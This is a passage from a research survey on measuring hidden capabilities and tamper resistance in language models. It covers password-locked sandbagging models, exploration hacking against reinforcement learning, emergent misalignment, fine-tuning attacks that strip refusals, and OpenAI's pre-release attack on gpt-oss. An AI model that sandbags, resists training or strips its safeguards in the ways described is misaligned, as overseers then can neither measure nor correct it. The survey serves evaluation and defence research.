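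In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models whose true ability they knew. They fine-tuned each model to do its best when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The team could then measure a model's ability with the password and see how much of that ability an attack recovered without the password.

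Under one definition, a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out. For example, it is reasonable to ask a model to translate from French like a professional, but not to paste a French dictionary into the prompt, because the dictionary supplies much of the ability. This definition fits closed models well because it covers exactly what users could obtain with prompts.

On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. One worked solution can't teach a model to program, so where one example was enough, the training must have uncovered an ability that was already there. Even training on the weak model's own answers slightly raised scores on two of the four main tasks.

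The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on answers from an older, weaker model, they outperformed that model but often stayed far below their true ability, however many examples were used. Testers who can't produce excellent answers may therefore underestimate a model. Greenblatt and colleagues raise this concern about Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier version of Claude.

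Training on examples from one locked subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password. Training on a subject that had never been locked did little to unlock the rest.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether investigators could use such methods to catch a sandbagging model. Their red team prepared five models, some of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The others did not sandbag, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as switching languages, to mislead a second team that had to identify the sandbaggers.

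Without training the models, the investigators classified only one of the five correctly. They could then fine-tune on up to 16 correct answers written by Claude Opus 4.1. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. However, some honest models also improved, and the investigators still classified only two of the five correctly. Training on tests where a model wasn't hiding anything didn't help, which agrees with what Greenblatt and colleagues found.

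Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on examples from the test itself to remove any sandbagging. This is sensible for measuring a dangerous ability, because the developer mainly needs the model to do its best, but it is a poor way to catch a sandbagger. Accusing a model of deception requires comparing it with honest models, for the same reason the worked example needs a control. The study had one team of investigators and only a few sandbagging models, so it can't show how often the method would fail.

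Newer work offers evidence of hidden ability that doesn't depend on training. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) found that fine-tuning recovered hidden abilities but that adding a fixed change to the activations did not. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) builds on that study with a method that instead sets the activations along one direction to the value they have when the model answers honestly. On 11 password-locked models, this recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between hidden and honest performance, about as much as fine-tuning.

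The method needs only two to five pairs of examples and leaves the weights unchanged. A direction estimated from grade-school science questions also brought out hidden knowledge of hazardous subjects. Those questions could hardly have taught the model hazardous biology, so the knowledge must already have been in the weights. But the direction depends on how the model came to sandbag, so one that works on a model fine-tuned to hide its abilities behind a password may not work on a model instructed to do badly.

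Password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag in pursuit of their own goals, because the lock can be a simple rule that a little training breaks. Greenblatt and colleagues found that small models locked from the start of their training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as those locked afterwards. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses a tougher kind of locked model, in which circuit breaking also changes the internal activations when the password is missing.

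### Can a model resist the training?

A model has a better chance of resisting when testers use reinforcement learning, because they have nothing to reward if it never makes a good attempt. Greenblatt and colleagues had this problem even though their model wasn't deliberately resisting. In each of 50 rounds, a locked model made 640 attempts and the team trained it on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding but worked much less well in mathematics, where the weak model that the locked model imitated rarely found a correct solution.

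A model could exploit this to avoid being trained. If it succeeded on average once in a million attempts, the chance of seeing a success in the 32,000 attempts of those 50 rounds would be about 3%. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to underperform in this way, and the models resisted reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks while still doing well on related tasks. The researchers also found that current leading models can reason explicitly about holding back their attempts if they know enough about their training.

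Training on correct answers should be harder to resist this way, because the testers supply the answers instead of leaving the model to find them. But a person or another model has to be able to write those answers. If the tested model's hidden ability exceeds that of every available person and model, testers may have only reinforcement learning. A low score after reinforcement learning is then weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

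### Bad behaviour after an attack

Similar controls don't work as well for propensity. A model needs many facts to give accurate answers about virology, but hardly any to become rude or to stop refusing.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this on two small models from another research group, one of which was trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful material. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the ordinary one. It should have been much harder to corrupt if a readiness to comply with harmful requests had to come from the removed material. So when a model quickly becomes willing to do harm, that speed is poor evidence that it was already inclined to.

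Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can also produce others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of answers containing code with undisclosed security holes. The model then gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans in conversations unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

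The unwanted behaviour largely disappeared when the users in the examples asked for the same insecure code for a computer security class. The model seems to have learned something broader from the original examples than how to write bad code, perhaps that it was the kind of assistant that harms its users. The behaviour depended largely on the intentions the examples implied, but somebody who saw only the final model might conclude that fine-tuning had exposed its true character.

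Nearly any model trained on a wide range of text can play a villain, but that doesn't mean it tends to act like one. Pre-training includes plenty of fiction about evil machines, which would explain why the model could play this character so readily. The character could be described as hidden in the model all along, but only in the sense that the model already had the ability to play it.

Changing the situation is a better test of a model's disposition than changing its weights. In one experiment in *Propensities Please* (2026), a study of how to expose models that only pretend to share their developers' aims, the researchers told a model that a high score on a dangerous-capability test would get it modified, and that it should secretly do badly. They then compared its answers to harmless questions with and without a note claiming that the questions belonged to such a test. If the model scores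 lower with the note, lack of ability can't be the reason. Because the researchers supplied the motive, the experiment shows how to measure such a disposition but not how common it is.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples can still support some conclusions about the original model. Suppose a model refuses to discuss poisons, then answers accurately after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples unrelated to poisons. The examples can explain why it stopped refusing, but they didn't teach it toxicology. A tester can fairly conclude that the original model already had that knowledge and that its refusals didn't withstand that much training. The answers are not evidence that the original model had a hidden goal of helping poisoners.

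## How should weight attacks be run and scored?

A model that withstands one fine-tuning attack may not withstand the same attack with slightly different settings. The result can change with the training data, the size and number of the training steps, the software, or how the model is questioned afterwards. Someone who has downloaded the weights can keep changing these until an attack works, so testers who try only one combination learn very little about what that person could do.

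### How small changes overturned published claims

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examines two defences whose developers had said they would withstand fine-tuning. Several of the researchers also worked on the ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

One defence is representation noising, or RepNoise, which scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. Its developers reported that the protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The other is tamper attack resistance, or TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR and describes it as the first method to withstand the paper's red-teaming. TAR's developers ran 28 attacks and claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 training steps.

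Qi and colleagues began by repeating the original attacks. The program used to test RepNoise always presented the training examples in the same order, so every run gave the same result. They shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three step sizes, the most successful run made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one. They also repeated three of the attacks on TAR. Its developers had reported that two of these left the model's score on hazardous biology near chance and that the third raised it to about 45%. For each attack, the best of five runs exceeded 60%, close to the model's score before the defence.

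The published figures fell within the range of the five runs, so they weren't wrong. But an attacker can keep the best run and throw away the rest.

The attacks also succeeded more consistently when the team replaced the developers' training program with a widely used one from Hugging Face, and RepNoise then gave no more protection than the ordinary model had. With TAR, the first few training steps produced enormous gradients, which probably damaged the model before it could learn anything. When the team began with smaller steps, training went smoothly and the attack always recovered most of the lost score. So TAR may have worked largely by making the start of training unstable, a common problem that engineers know how to fix.

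One early TAR model failed without any fine-tuning. It scored about 25% on multiple-choice questions when testers looked only at which answer letter it gave the highest probability, but more than 45% when they asked the same questions in its usual chat format and read its full answers. A later version fixed this but was overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

The developers' averaging of their results also hid a failure. Of the 28 attacks, 20 used the same training data with different settings, and only two used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute. Both LoRA attacks broke the defence, as the original paper reported, but its main table gave the average of all 28. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model at 25% and two raise it to 60%. The average is 27.5%, which suggests the defence worked, even though a sensible attacker would use one of the two attacks that broke it.

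Casper and colleagues describe a similar gap across the whole field. Developers often report that their defences withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. But Casper and colleagues know of no defence of these kinds that withstood more than several hundred training steps when other researchers attacked it.

### The TamperBench protocol

TamperBench replaces the single attack with a search. Hossain and colleagues use the following procedure for each model:

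1. They measure the unaltered model. It answers StrongREJECT's harmful requests, which a judge scores from 0 to 1, and 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a ten-choice exam in 14 subjects that they use to measure general ability.
2. They take one of the nine attacks, and a search program picks settings for it, such as the size and number of the training steps.
3. They run the attack and measure the altered model in the same way.
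4. The program uses the results so far to pick new settings, and they repeat the attack until they have 40 trials. The program looks only for the highest harm score.
5. They discard every trial that lowered the MMLU-Pro score by more than 10% of its starting value, and keep the most harmful trial that remains.
6. When they have done this for every attack, they report the worst result and the averages.

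In symbols, let $h_t$ be the harm score after trial $t$, $u_t$ the MMLU-Pro score after that trial, and $u_0$ the score before any attack. The result for attack $a$ is

$$H(a)=\max_{t\,:\,u_t\ge 0.9\,u_0}h_t.$$

The worst-case score is the largest $H(a)$ over all nine attacks, and the malicious average is the mean of $H(a)$ over the harmful ones.

For example, suppose a model scores 50% on MMLU-Pro before the attack, so an attacked copy has to score at least 45%. One trial gives a harm score of 0.70 and an MMLU-Pro score of 48%, a second gives 0.80 and 46%, and a third gives 0.90 but only 30%. The suite records 0.80 because the third trial falls below the 45% minimum.

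The worst case shows the greatest risk the testers found. The average across attacks gives some idea of how hard it would be for an attacker to find one that works, because a model with a high average fails against nearly any attack.

The protocol runs 40 trials of each of eight fine-tuning attacks on each of 21 models, which requires 6,720 rounds of fine-tuning. The ninth attack, on the embeddings, takes seven or eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning attack, so the team ran it with one fixed configuration that had worked well in earlier research. Its fairly mild results may be partly due to the lack of a search over configurations.

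The amount of training data also affects how strong an attack the search finds. In a side experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, raising the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 increased the best harm score from about 0.63 to about 0.70. Letting the search choose among several training algorithms made no real difference. A suite with limited computing time should probably vary the data before the algorithm.

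### Results for 21 models

All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74. Among the ordinary models with seven or eight billion weights, the worst-case scores ranged only from 0.86 to 0.90 and the malicious averages from 0.82 to 0.85. The suite hardly distinguishes between these models, so a company has little reason to prefer one for its resistance to tampering.

The smallest models appeared slightly more resistant, but mostly because they gave worse answers. The malicious average was 0.76 for the unfinished version of Qwen3 0.6B and 0.84 for the 8B version. Both refused about equally often after the attacks, but the small model's harmful answers were less specific and less convincing.

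Jailbreak-tuning was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models. In all 14 cases, the most effective form was one that gives a justification for answering alongside each harmful request in the training data. This attack averaged 0.84, slightly above ordinary harmful fine-tuning, which averaged 0.82 when it adjusted every weight and 0.81 with LoRA. A suite without jailbreak-tuning would have underestimated the worst case for most models, though usually not by much.

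Fine-tuning on book extracts containing no harmful examples also raised harm scores with little loss of ability. On the finished version of Llama 3 8B, the two attacks that used harmless data had an average harm score of 0.35. These scores come from a search for the most damaging settings, so a typical customer's fine-tuning would presumably do less damage.

Hossain and colleagues ran shorter searches of 30 trials on two larger models. Harmful fine-tuning with LoRA scored 0.86 on Qwen3 32B and 0.93 on Llama 3 70B, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 on the 8B versions. They tried jailbreak-tuning on only one of the larger models, Qwen3 32B, where it scored 0.88, compared with 0.89 on Qwen3 8B. The larger models' higher scores under LoRA may reflect better answers more than weaker refusals, which is what the team found when comparing small models.

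### Why an attacked model has to stay useful

Without a utility limit, such as TamperBench's 10% rule, a search for the highest harm score can select a model that complies with every request but is almost useless. Qwen3 8B originally scored 59% on MMLU-Pro. When Hossain and colleagues selected the most harmful fully fine-tuned version and ignored its other abilities, it scored 18%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. StrongREJECT's judge may not detect this damage, because a confident, detailed answer can still be wrong.

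The 10% limit is somewhat arbitrary. Raising it to 20% increased the harm scores further, especially for two of the smaller Qwen3 models. Also, not every attacker would care about general ability. Someone who wants a model to write abusive messages doesn't need it to have engineering skills, so for that threat the limit could make a model look safer than it is.

A defence can also damage a model before anyone attacks it. The TAR developers released a protected version of Llama 3 8B that appeared to resist the attacks well. According to one of the team's two judges, its malicious average afterwards was 0.41, compared with 0.76 for the ordinary model. But before the attacks, the protected model had scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the ordinary one. Part of the shortfall came from not following instructions, since 22% of its answers didn't give the letter that the test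 asked for. A more forgiving marker raised the score only to 24%, so TAR had also substantially damaged the model's knowledge or reasoning.

TAR made refusals more durable. After the malicious attacks, the protected model refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the ordinary Llama. But the protected model had also lost half its ability, and few people would choose it when they could download the ordinary one.

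TamperBench measures utility loss relative to the model the attack started from. An attacked copy of the TAR model therefore needs to score only about 16% on MMLU-Pro to pass the utility check, whereas a copy of the ordinary model needs about 40%. Testers should report separately how much ability the model lost to the defence and how much more it lost to the attack. Otherwise a defence could lower the harm score simply by making the model worse at everything.

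### How tamper-resistant training works

Several defences simulate an attack during training. The developer makes a temporary copy of the model, fine-tunes it on harmful data as an attacker would, and checks what happened. The developer then adjusts the original model so that the next simulated attack will be less successful. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, summarise these methods in one formula:

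$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda R(\theta'),\qquad \theta'=\text{SimAttack}(\theta).$$

The first term, $L_{\text{align}}$, keeps the released model safe and useful. The attacked copy has weights $\theta'$, $R$ is a penalty based on that copy's behavior, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The choice of penalty $R$ determines what outcome training aims for after a real attack. If $R$ is large when the copy complies with harmful requests, training pushes the model to keep refusing. If $R$ is instead large when the copy still works well on harmless tasks, training pushes the model to lose its general capabilities when someone fine-tunes it on harmful data, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

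RepNoise and several other defences don't simulate an attack. The others train the model to refuse even when its activations or weights have shifted slightly, in the hope that it will also refuse after a little fine-tuning.

Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to two versions of Llama 3 and one of Qwen3, each with eight billion weights. They then ran the attacks and got the results below.

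| Defence | What the developer does | Result after the malicious attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | Penalises the progress that one simulated harmful training step would make | Average harm within 0.04 of the undefended model on finished Llama 3 and Qwen3 |
| CRL | Groups the activations for harmful requests together, so that the model can't give detailed answers | As for Booster |
| RSN-Tune | Trains refusals into the neurons that matter for safety but not for general tasks | As for Booster |
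| SDD | Teaches fluent but irrelevant answers to harmful requests, so that harmful fine-tuning damages other abilities | As for Booster |
| CTRL | Rewrites training text into more predictable wording | Average harm still at least 0.70 on the Llama models, which lost most of their general ability |
| T-Vaccine | Trains refusals while disturbing the activations in selected layers | As for CTRL |
| TAR | Trains against simulated fine-tuning attacks | Average harm fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on finished Llama 3, with no effect on the other two |

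None of the seven methods gave strong protection, but the table reports results for TamperBench's versions of them, which may not show every method at its best. The team changed some settings, such as raising SDD's step size to 40 times the one in the original paper because the smaller one did almost nothing. They couldn't get RSN-Tune to work even with its developers' own program. The damage from CTRL seems to come from the training data, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same data was just as destructive.

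CRL shows how much a conclusion can depend on the version of a test. In an earlier abstract, Hossain and colleagues described Triplet, apparently the same defence under another name, as a leading method, but they dropped this claim from the published abstract. In the published results for the model released by CRL's developers, the defence lowered the harm score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but did not change the average for malicious fine-tuning.

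### Matching the attack to the threat

Some of these defences did better against a weaker attacker. Hossain and colleagues limited fine-tuning to 64 steps and made only 2% of the training data harmful. They tuned the settings of two defences, Booster and a simplified version of TAR, against this attack, then searched again for attacks on the resulting models. Booster lowered the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the unfinished version of Llama 3 8B. The simplified TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on the finished version. Under full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, the harm score was still at least 0.82 for every version of both defences.

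Booster could be worth using when the training data might contain a few harmful examples. A business that trains a model on customer messages might include some by accident, and an attacker using a hosted service might hide some in a large harmless file. But Booster would be a poor reason to release the weights of a dangerous model, because anyone who downloads them can train on only harmful data for as long as they like.

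Zloczower and colleagues tested the effect of longer training. They applied six defences to four models and attacked each combination at three step sizes, which gave 72 runs. Each attack trained the model on the same 9,000 harmful examples three times, and the team measured harm and general ability at 21 points during training. By the end, all 72 models were more harmful than at the start, by an average of 0.37 on the StrongREJECT scale.

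Even a tiny increase counts towards the 72, so the comparison with unprotected models is more informative. On Llama 3.1 8B, at the largest step size, all six protected models finished within 0.013 of the unprotected one. But a defence called VAA kept harm low on one model, Zephyr 7B, throughout the attack, and in several other runs harm rose only as the model lost general ability. In those cases, the attacker would have had to accept a less capable model or try something else.

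The developer has to choose a defence before release, while the attacker can study the released weights and then decide how long to train. TAR's simulated attacks last 64 steps, but a real attack can last thousands. A developer could use more compute to simulate longer attacks, but an attacker could still train for longer.

Some attackers may not need to train the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, argues that people who run a model on their own machines can manipulate its prompts or activations for much less than the cost of fine-tuning. This could be a particular problem for defences that make a model collapse under harmful fine-tuning, because an attack on the activations doesn't change the weights and may never trigger the collapse.

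### Measuring the work an attack takes

Casper and colleagues note that results are hard to compare because researchers measure the work an attack takes in different ways, including training steps, tokens, computing time and effort.

Steps are the most common unit and one of the least informative. The program processes a batch of examples at each step, so

$$\text{examples processed}=\text{steps}\times\text{batch size}.$$

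A thousand training steps cover 16,000 examples with TamperBench's batches of 16, but 64,000 with batches of 64, the largest that Qi and colleagues used. Some examples will be repeats if training goes through the data more than once. Step size also matters, since a hundred large steps can change a model more than a thousand tiny ones.

This confusion between examples and steps affects comparisons of what developers claim with what outsiders find. Casper and colleagues give the developers' claims in examples and the outside results in steps, while Hossain and colleagues, citing the same comparison, use steps for both. In batches of 16, 10,000 examples is 625 steps, and in batches of 64 it's about 156. Some of the claims may therefore be closer to the outside results than they appear. Qi and colleagues reran the developers' own attacks, so the failures they found are better evidence of exaggerated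 claims.

Computing time and money are easier to relate to a real attacker than step counts. Casper and colleagues warn that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The 10,000-step attack on the filtered biology models took about 17 hours on two graphics cards, which would cost about $68 at an assumed rental price of $2 per hour for each card. The filtered models were very resistant by the standards of this research, but that cost would deter few serious attackers.

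The cost of an attack includes every trial used to find good settings, not just the winning run, so someone who needs 40 trials pays for all 40. But once that person uploads the altered model, others can use it without paying for the search or having the skill to repeat it.

The need for data may be a better obstacle, though not to an attacker who only wants to remove refusals. Teaching a model a hazardous subject it never learned requires good material on that subject, which may be expensive, secret or hard for a beginner to recognise. Casper and colleagues say it's unclear how much of an obstacle this is.

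A suite could combine these measures by reporting how harm and general ability change as the budget grows, as Zloczower and colleagues do with what they call cost curves. If $h(b)$ and $u(b)$ are the harm and utility scores after an attack with budget $b$, the cost of reaching a harm level $\tau$ is

$$B_\tau=\min\{\,b:\ h(b)\ge\tau\ \text{and}\ u(b)\ge 0.9\,u_0\,\}.$$

Suppose an ordinary model reaches the chosen level after 20 steps and a protected one after 600. The defence has made the attack 30 times as long, but if the 600 steps cost $3, it has added less than $3 to the attacker's bill. Testers should report both the ratio, which is useful for comparing defences, and the dollar amount, which is useful for deciding whether to release a model.

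### The limits of TamperBench

TamperBench covers only part of what an attacker could do. Hossain and colleagues studied safeguards that make a model refuse, but not those that keep it ignorant of a subject, and they ran the full set of attacks only on small models. Casper and colleagues list several other ways to alter a model, such as pruning it, merging it with another model, or storing its weights less precisely. Researchers have rarely tested these against tamper-resistant training.

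The search could miss strong attacks. It looks for the most harmful model and applies the utility limit only afterwards, so it may use many of its 40 trials on settings that ruin the model. A search that took the limit into account from the start might find more harmful behaviour within that limit. Taking the highest of many slightly noisy scores causes a smaller error in the other direction, because that score will usually be a little too high.

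The utility test is also short. For a model that scores 45% on 560 questions, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way, almost as large as the 4.5-point loss the limit allows. Comparing answers to the same questions before and after an attack reduces this uncertainty, but a trial close to the limit could still pass or fail by luck.

MMLU-Pro is a reasonable guide to most other abilities. When an attack lowered the MMLU-Pro score by 10% or more, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. But changes in MMLU-Pro scores did not correlate with changes on LAB-Bench, a test of practical skills in biology research. Testers who are worried about biological weapons need a utility test that covers those skills.

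### What a report should disclose

Most of the disagreements over RepNoise and TAR came from details that few readers would have thought to ask about. To let others repeat a test and judge its result, a report should give at least:

- the exact version of the model, and which kinds of attack the testers allowed;
- the type and amount of training data, including whether it covers the subject of the test;
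- every setting they searched, the number of trials, and the total computing time including failed trials;
- how many times they repeated each attack with different random choices, with the best and worst results;
- the training software, the format of the test questions, and the method for extracting answers;
- the judge and its version;
- general ability before the defence, after the defence and after the attack;
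- the result of each attack separately, with the worst case at least as prominent as the average.

The choice of judge can affect the score noticeably. TamperBench's malicious average for the ordinary Llama 3 8B was 0.85 when a language model applied StrongREJECT's rubric and 0.76 when the judge was a smaller model trained to imitate those scores.

Qi and colleagues also recommend that developers limit their claims to the attacks they tested. They give the example of burglary safes, where a TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A similar claim for a model might be that its refusals withstood LoRA fine-tuning on up to 1,000 harmful examples, in 40 trials with five repeats each, and that nobody tested direct edits to the weights. This claim is less impressive than calling the safeguard tamper-resistant, but another team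 could check it.

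## How have developers and outside evaluators used fine-tuning attacks before release?

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss are the best-documented case of a developer using fine-tuning attacks on a model before deciding whether to release its weights. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the model refused unsafe prompts, which poorly predicts how it will behave after fine-tuning. OpenAI instead tried to fine-tune gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared the fine-tuned model with models that people could already use.

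### The attack on gpt-oss

The study focuses on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models OpenAI released. OpenAI assumed an attacker who knows machine learning well, can collect specialist data and can spend at least a million dollars on computing time, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. The last assumption is slightly odd because, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors, or about $4.2 million at an assumed $2 an hour. An attacker with several million dollars would be limited more by expertise and data than by computing time.

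OpenAI trained one version of a model to stop refusing by using reinforcement learning to reward compliance with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its performance on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

For biology, OpenAI combined this with further training in which the model could browse the web, because browsing had greatly improved earlier models' scores on similar tests. The training data included public biology questions, OpenAI's own material, and laboratory protocols into which o3, a closed OpenAI model, had inserted mistakes for gpt-oss to find. gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts at finding such mistakes.

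The team compared the attacked model with a version of o3 that doesn't refuse and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | What it measures | Expert score | Attacked gpt-oss and o3 | Attacked gpt-oss and other open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in papers, in multiple-choice form | 80% | gpt-oss one point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
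| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | gpt-oss worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | gpt-oss worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining why an experiment failed, using 52 unpublished protocols | 80th percentile of 12 experts | gpt-oss worse | Clearly better than all of them |

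The attack was necessary on the Gryphon test because the released model refused to answer and scored zero, while the attacked model scored above the experts. Refusals weren't the obstacle on ProtocolQA, and there the attacked model still scored below the experts despite the extra training. OpenAI attributes most of the improvement in biology to the browser and the absence of refusals, so the additional biology training probably taught the model fairly little.

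SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, worked with OpenAI on four more tests. On average, the attacked model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve hidden text. The model had a terminal and a browser, but OpenAI blocked websites that contained solutions. On the professional-level challenges, which OpenAI kept for the final test, the model's scores rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. OpenAI also tested models on five simulated computer networks, and none of the models, including o3, broke into any network without hints.

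The original gpt-oss had never refused in these tests, so removing refusals couldn't help. Browsing didn't help much either. The trained model left the browser unused 74% of the time and found something useful with it only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early.

OpenAI tried several other ways to raise the cyber scores, including training on another model's successful solutions, but none added more than four percentage points. Repeated attempts were more promising, as OpenAI estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges if given 367 attempts at each. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching public code for flaws on a private machine, but doing so on somebody else's live network would attract attention.

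### How the results affected the release

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help with creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below High. Since the attacked version of gpt-oss was generally no better than o3, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that it was below High too. OpenAI says the results contributed to its decision to release the model, which came out on 5 August 2025.

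The argument is convincing for cybersecurity, where the attack achieved almost nothing, but weaker for biology. gpt-oss scored below o3 on three of OpenAI's own four tests, but about the same as o3 on SecureBio's tests, and o3 was itself near the limit. According to the *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, o3 beat the expert score on every biology test in use except ProtocolQA. The biology argument therefore depended heavily on ProtocolQA, and METR found that an early version of that test had overstated models' performance. OpenAI corrected it and ran all the models again.

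Comparing scores with o3 also doesn't account for monitoring, which a hosted model like o3 has and a downloaded copy of gpt-oss lacks. A capability limit that is safe for a hosted model may therefore be too high for an open-weight one.

The attack may also have been too weak. OpenAI says its training data were fairly small and incomplete, and its tools were simple. It didn't try restoring the biology documents it had filtered out before pre-training, although it expected no quick gains from doing so. However, it used its most effective reinforcement learning methods, which few attackers had in 2025. The study is good evidence of what a capable team could have done with gpt-oss at the time, but not of what attackers can do with better methods years later.

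### What METR could check

METR reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release, but didn't carry out an attack of its own. OpenAI gave METR an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from o4-mini, another OpenAI model that had been through the same kind of attack. OpenAI asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, but didn't ask whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

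METR made 17 recommendations and called six of them urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine, but METR counts eight, apparently because it considers the ninth only partly addressed. The review improved the study. OpenAI added the protocols with planted mistakes after METR asked for training data closer to ProtocolQA, and it reported results for a version of the model with refusals removed but no extra biology training.

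OpenAI only partly addressed METR's most important recommendation, which was to say in advance what results would lead it to classify a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds internally for biology and chemistry, but it didn't disclose them or explain how it chose them. Outsiders can therefore check much of how OpenAI ran the tests, but not whether it applied the thresholds it had set.

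METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says the approval requirement didn't change its conclusions, although it removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. The arrangement is much better than no review, but it is far from an independent test.

### Marginal risk

OpenAI made a second argument for release, which was that gpt-oss added little to what people could already do with other open models. This is an argument about marginal risk. Let $R_0$ be the risk of serious harm from existing models and tools, and $R_1$ the risk after a new model comes out. The marginal risk is

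$$\Delta R=R_1-R_0.$$

Developers usually compare test scores because they can't measure either quantity directly. On most of OpenAI's biology tests, another open model already did about as well as gpt-oss did after the attack. OpenAI attacked only its own model, and attacking the others would probably have raised their scores too, so the comparison is more likely to overstate than understate what gpt-oss added. The exception was TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss clearly beat the other open models even before the attack, so its release did make some new ability publicly available.

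The choice of baseline can change how an evaluation result is interpreted. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3 on a multi-step simulated network attack. According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, which the agencies considered the best open model for such attacks in June 2026, reached step 11, and leading American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 therefore looks like a substantial advance over other open models but unremarkable compared with the best closed ones. The steps vary in difficulty, so the size of the advance is uncertain. The comparison with open models is more relevant, however, because an attacker who wants to avoid monitoring and account checks can't easily use a closed model instead.

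Test scores also don't measure how many people can run a model. Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model with 30 billion weights, in August 2026. Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy of the model card, shows Muse Glimmer scoring below Kimi K3 on all six biology and chemistry tests. Meta concludes that Muse Glimmer is unlikely to make new threats possible. But Kimi K3 is a download of about 1.56 terabytes, according to Forkast, while a compressed Muse Glimmer takes up less than 20 gigabytes and runs on a good home computer. For someone who can't run Kimi K3, the better comparison is with Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B, which are about the same size as Muse Glimmer. Muse Glimmer beats both on two of the six tests and neither on one, so Meta's conclusion still seems reasonable, but because of this comparison rather than the one with Kimi K3.

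A release may also make other models less safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that attackers may be able to use an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. A comparison of biology scores wouldn't detect this risk.

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that small increases add up. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test of some dangerous ability, and experts agree that a score of 60 would be intolerable. Each new model scores three points more than the last, and each developer considers three points negligible. After $n$ releases, the best score is

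$$40+3n,$$

and the seventh release takes it to 61, though no developer has made a large increase.

The developer of the seventh model may well be right to reply that a rival would probably have released something similar within months, so holding back would have achieved little. But all seven developers could have made the same argument, so it can't be the only test. A fixed limit avoids this problem because the seventh model crosses 60 regardless of what came before it. OpenAI recognises the problem and recommends considering absolute risk as well, so its comparison with o3 matters more than its comparison with other open models.

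### How many developers run these attacks?

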